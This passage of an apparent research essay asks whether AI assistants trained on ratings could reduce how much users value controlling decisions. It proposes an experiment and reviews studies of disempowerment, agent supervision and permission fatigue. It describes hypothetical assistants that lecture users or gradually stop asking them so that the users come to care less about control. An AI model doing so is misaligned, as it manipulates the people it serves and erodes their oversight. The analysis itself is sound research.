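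A 14-minute conversation about politics is also very different from the slow influence in many of the theoretical cases, where an assistant makes small remarks for months or the user gets used to being bypassed.

An open attempt to talk someone out of wanting control could backfire. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that persuasive messages made people in the US and the UK feel that their freedom was more threatened, and that people found such messages less acceptable. A user who felt this way about her assistant might want the final say more than before.

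How long the effects last also matters. In the ask-or-act example, the lecture is worthwhile only if its effect lasts longer than three days. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports effects that lasted up to 21 days. In that experiment, AI systems tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views. They reduced people's confidence in their views, but there was no sign that they could increase it. If the same were true of control, an assistant could weaken a user's insistence on being asked more easily than strengthen it. However, people can become less sure of a view and still act on it.

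### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured people's control premium before and after extended use of an assistant. Bartling and colleagues' method could be adapted to do this, with extra measurements to distinguish a fall in *w* from changes that look like one.

Suppose participants earn 10 points each time they or an assistant properly does a job, such as answering a batch of messages. A participant knows that she succeeds 70% of the time when she makes the decisions. She names the lowest success rate at which she would let an assistant act without asking her. The researchers have several versions of the assistant with known success rates, and her answer determines which versions she would hand the job to.

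If she says 84%, the delegation lottery is worth 8.4 points on average and the control lottery 7, so her premium is 1.4 points, or 20%. If she says 77% three months later, her premium has halved. The drop can't come simply from greater trust in the assistant she has used, because the question fixes the success rate. As in the original experiment, she would also value both gambles outside the game, in case her attitude to risk had changed.

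Several other things would need measuring at the same time:

- **Her beliefs about reliability.** The researchers could pay her for accurately predicting how many of the next 100 jobs her own assistant will do properly. Comparing her prediction with the results would show whether she had learned about the assistant or been misled.
- **Her own ability.** After months of delegating, she may succeed less often when she decides for herself. The researchers would have to measure this again and tell her the result, or a loss of skill could look like a loss of interest in control.
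- **The time that deciding takes.** Both options should take her equally long. Otherwise, someone who is merely tired of prompts would seem to care less about control.

The experiment would need three randomly assigned groups: one with no assistant, one with an assistant whose behaviour stays fixed, and one with an initially identical assistant that keeps learning from participants' satisfaction ratings. If the premium fell equally in both groups with assistants but not in the group without, using an assistant would be enough to lower *w*. If it fell further with the assistant that learns from ratings, while the quality of the work stayed the same, that would be evidence that the training objective made a difference. Measuring the premium again a few weeks after participants stopped using the assistants would show whether the change lasts.

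If the premium varies between people as much as it did in Zurich, the experiment would need about 55 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half the average premium, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of a quarter of the average premium would take about 220 per group. The groups would need to be larger if people dropped out, as some probably would over three months.

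## Observation of assistants in use

Nobody has run that experiment, but companies already have detailed records of how often people hand over decisions to assistants, how they rate the results, and how closely they supervise agents that act for them. These records don't measure *w*, but the ratings are relevant to the theory because, if people give higher ratings when an assistant decides for them, training on those ratings would reward the assistant for deciding.

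The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

### What the study measured

To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations in this sample. A small language model discarded irrelevant ones, such as routine coding, which left about 110,000. A larger model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on several scales and described what had happened in it. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group.

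In a separate check, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale. The small model wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger one would have rated moderate or severe.

The main scales measure "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential for a conversation to leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't fit their own values. It comes in three kinds:

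- Reality distortion potential: the assistant could distort the user's beliefs, for instance by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user leaves moral judgments to the assistant, such as whether they are a good person or their partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion potential: the user leaves personal decisions or actions to the assistant, for instance by sending a breakup message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

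Reality distortion mostly falls under the "misled" case. In the other two kinds, the user gives up a judgment or a decision, which is closer to giving up control. But Sharma and colleagues consider deference harmful only if it leads people to act against their authentic values. A user whose assistant had lowered her *w* would count as disempowered only if her new indifference wasn't authentic, and their method can't determine whether it was.

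They also rated four "amplifying factors", which might make disempowerment more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, depending on it, being attached to it and being in a vulnerable state. Treating it as an authority seems closest to a low *w*. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, which is the reverse of an approval prompt, where the assistant asks the user. However, the classifier also flagged many users who made Claude call *them* master.

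Dependence is harder to interpret. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first, and one summary quotes the words "I can not make a decision and just cry". A person who says this has lost some of her ability to decide, but may still want to make her own decisions as much as ever.

### How often people hand over judgment

Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates, as shares of all conversations:

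| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Treating the assistant as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Depending on the assistant | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |

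Even reality distortion, the most common kind of severe disempowerment potential, reaches that level in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Action distortion potential is the most common of the three kinds at the mild and moderate levels but the rarest at the severe level. Many people ask Claude what to do, but very few let it make decisions across their whole lives.

The rate is about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% in those about software development. Both figures include moderate as well as severe ratings, for any of the three kinds, so we can't compare them directly with the one-in-a-thousand rate.

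Users mostly asked for this kind of help and accepted it with little objection. Within a conversation, most of those who left actions to Claude kept returning for guidance on the next step, though a substantial number handed over bigger and bigger decisions. This is weak evidence against assistants making people care less about control within a single conversation. The study can't show whether this happens over months, because it doesn't link conversations from the same user.

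Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that people had actually adopted false beliefs or acted against their values, and found them in 0.048% and 0.018% of conversations respectively. Some users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". These users seem to have still cared about speaking for themselves, since they complained about whose message it was as well as how it was received. The method is therefore poorly suited to detecting a fall in *w*, because someone who had stopped caring who wrote her messages would have no such regret to express.

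### The rise during 2025

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues studied trends using over 500,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over this period, especially after May 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, and a change caused only by new models should have been more sudden. Users were also rating more conversations about high-risk topics such as mental health and relationships, but this can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics.

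The rate could rise without anyone caring less about control. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started giving feedback. People may also have had fewer basic failures to complain about as models improved, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

### Do people prefer it?

Across the whole sample, 79.8% of ratings were thumbs-up. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, the share was higher in conversations where the potential for it was moderate or severe. The share was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

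Timing could explain some of the preference for flagged conversations. The monthly share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 73–76% in late 2024 to 81–84% from May 2025 onwards, when flagged conversations were also more common. If flagged conversations were twice as common from May onwards, and users rated them exactly like other conversations from the same month, 80.7% of their ratings would be thumbs-up, about a point above average. Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns across topics but don't mention adjusting for the date.

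If the preference is real, it could supply part of the training signal that the theory requires. Under real-time reward, the ask-or-act assistant gains by getting its user to care less about control. Ratings would have the same effect only if people rated an assistant higher when it decided for them, the assistant could make them more willing to let it decide, and training rewarded it for the higher ratings that followed.

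The thumbs-up data support only the first of these conditions, and only indirectly, because they compare different conversations rather than two replies to the same request. If the other conditions don't hold, an assistant trained on ratings might just learn to decide for people who already want it to. Similarly, the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated feedback learned to pick out susceptible users.

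Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If so, many people already had a low *w* for some decisions, and Claude gave them what they wanted. This seems plausible, since people have long asked priests, parents and astrologers what to do. A considered wish to delegate can also be legitimate. The regrets suggest that some users wanted to defer less than they thought, although people also regret advice just because it turned out badly.

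Anthropic emphasises that users give up their judgment voluntarily and are not "passively manipulated". That fits what users typed, but their requests don't show what led them to want this.

### Testing a preference model

Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people prefer, then use its scores as the reward when training a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

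The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 replies to each, and another model judged which replies supported disempowerment. Choosing the replies that a preference model scored highest made little difference to how common disempowering replies were. The preference model's scores therefore neither reproduced the apparent tilt in users' ratings nor counteracted it.

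In one of their examples, two replies differ mainly in who decides. A user with a work deadline hasn't eaten by 1pm and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The first reply orders the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The second also recommends eating before going back to work, but adds that the user knows their own situation better and asks which option sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first reply 0.84 and the second −0.14.

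Since the advice is so similar, the gap might reflect a preference for being told what to do. But the user had asked not to decide, so the first reply also followed instructions better. It is also debatable whether telling someone to have lunch disempowers them. Sharma and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the preference model favouring a disempowering reply. They acknowledge that their grader sometimes classified similar replies differently for no apparent reason.

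### How people supervise agents

Coding agents provide more direct evidence about control because the software can record each approval, refusal and interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervised Claude Code, which at that time asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

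Interruptions also rose with experience. A "turn" is the agent's work from the user's message until the agent stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one when prompted and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who has turned the prompts off has to watch and step in. This is reasonable, and it suggests that experienced users haven't all stopped caring. But it doesn't show that they keep as much control as before, since someone who approves every action has many more chances to say no than someone who interrupts one turn in eleven.

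Users' reasons for interrupting aren't much evidence about *w* either. They most often interrupted to add missing technical context or correct the agent (32%), or because it was slow or doing too much (17%). In 7% of cases, they wanted to take the next step themselves, for example by testing the code. Some of these users may have wanted control for its own sake, but testing your own code is also sensible.

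The most experienced users are probably unusual as well. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures in February had averaged about five a day. Most people who disliked working with the agent would have left long before reaching that number.

### What people still decide

Approval rates for permission prompts can understate people's interest in control. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, almost exactly the rate that Giri and Raina reported for Kiro. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

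Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Conversations outside coding also fit this pattern. A Stanford team that Anthropic allowed to study its usage data found that over half of conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks to Claude (Anthropic, 2026). But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations.

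A single *w* for each person therefore seems wrong. A user might have a *w* of almost zero for choosing which file the agent edits and 5 for deciding what it builds. An assistant that learned her *w* from permission prompts and applied it to plans would bypass her on the decisions she cares about most.

### Fatigue, trust and caring less

Fatigue explains at least some of the approvals. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

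A drop within one session is much more likely to be caused by fading attention than by a change in values. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people working on real projects.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace most permission prompts with such checks by default for individual and team users. If the results hold in real use, these users lose little instrumental control, because approving a command without reading it gives no protection.

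But the change makes later records harder to interpret. If a user never sees a prompt, we can't infer anything about her *w* from the fact that she doesn't object. Switching manual approval back on is better evidence of a user's *w*, although some users may do it only because they distrust the automated check.

Other records suggest that much of the delegation reflects warranted trust. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People with a constant *w* would intervene less as an agent improved, because they would have less to correct.

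Experts also delegated more per instruction. Each of their instructions led to about twelve actions by Claude Code, compared with about five for a novice's. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. So the people who delegated the most per instruction were also the best able to say what they wanted and to notice when they didn't get it, which looks more like skill than indifference. However, Claude rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, and differences between people don't show how any one person changed.

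Companies could estimate *w* better by tracking decisions where quality hardly matters, such as what to call a new project. Suppose a user who always chose the name herself now accepts whatever the agent suggests. Greater trust in the agent's competence wouldn't explain the change very well, because it could get little wrong. She might just be tired of being asked, so the company would also need to make choosing a name as quick as accepting one.

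### Developers' rules and tests

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules about users' autonomy. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should try to do it the user's way. Claude should also consider the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic.

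The document gives the highest priority to not undermining human oversight of AI. That priority mainly concerns people's ability to identify and correct flaws in AI systems, not a user's wish to be asked before an assistant books a flight.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) addresses dependence, saying that Claude should avoid flattery and "fostering excessive engagement". OpenAI addresses manipulation in its announcement of an updated Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The announcement says the models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

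These rules seem to forbid the lecture about successful people. They are less clear about an assistant that skips a question whenever its user wouldn't mind, and so gradually gets her used to not being asked. The assistant respects her current wishes at each step, and as her *w* falls, respecting them requires it to ask less and less. The rule about long-term wellbeing might count against this, but only if being less interested in deciding is bad for her.

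Anthropic tests whether its models follow the constitution, and it reports results in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on testing that model. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, a page of notes on the test, an AI investigator creates situations in which the constitution asks for something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do. Each conversation then gets scores from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. In the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model scores "particularly high" on adherence.

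Such a test could catch a model that pressures people into giving up decisions. But it measures the model's behaviour in constructed situations, so it can't show whether real users come to care less about control after months of using the model.

Anthropic has also measured flattery in real conversations, and found it in 9% of conversations where people wanted personal guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. In a test that continued old conversations in which Claude had flattered people, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered them about half as often as its predecessor when the subject was relationships. Claude should therefore mislead fewer people, but a frank assistant can take over someone's decisions as easily as a flattering one.

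Anthropic acknowledges that reducing flattery won't be enough, because users often hand over their judgment without any encouragement. It also says that its safeguards mostly work on single exchanges and could miss patterns that develop over time. A gradual fall in *w* would be one of those patterns. Anthropic suggests studying individual users over longer periods.
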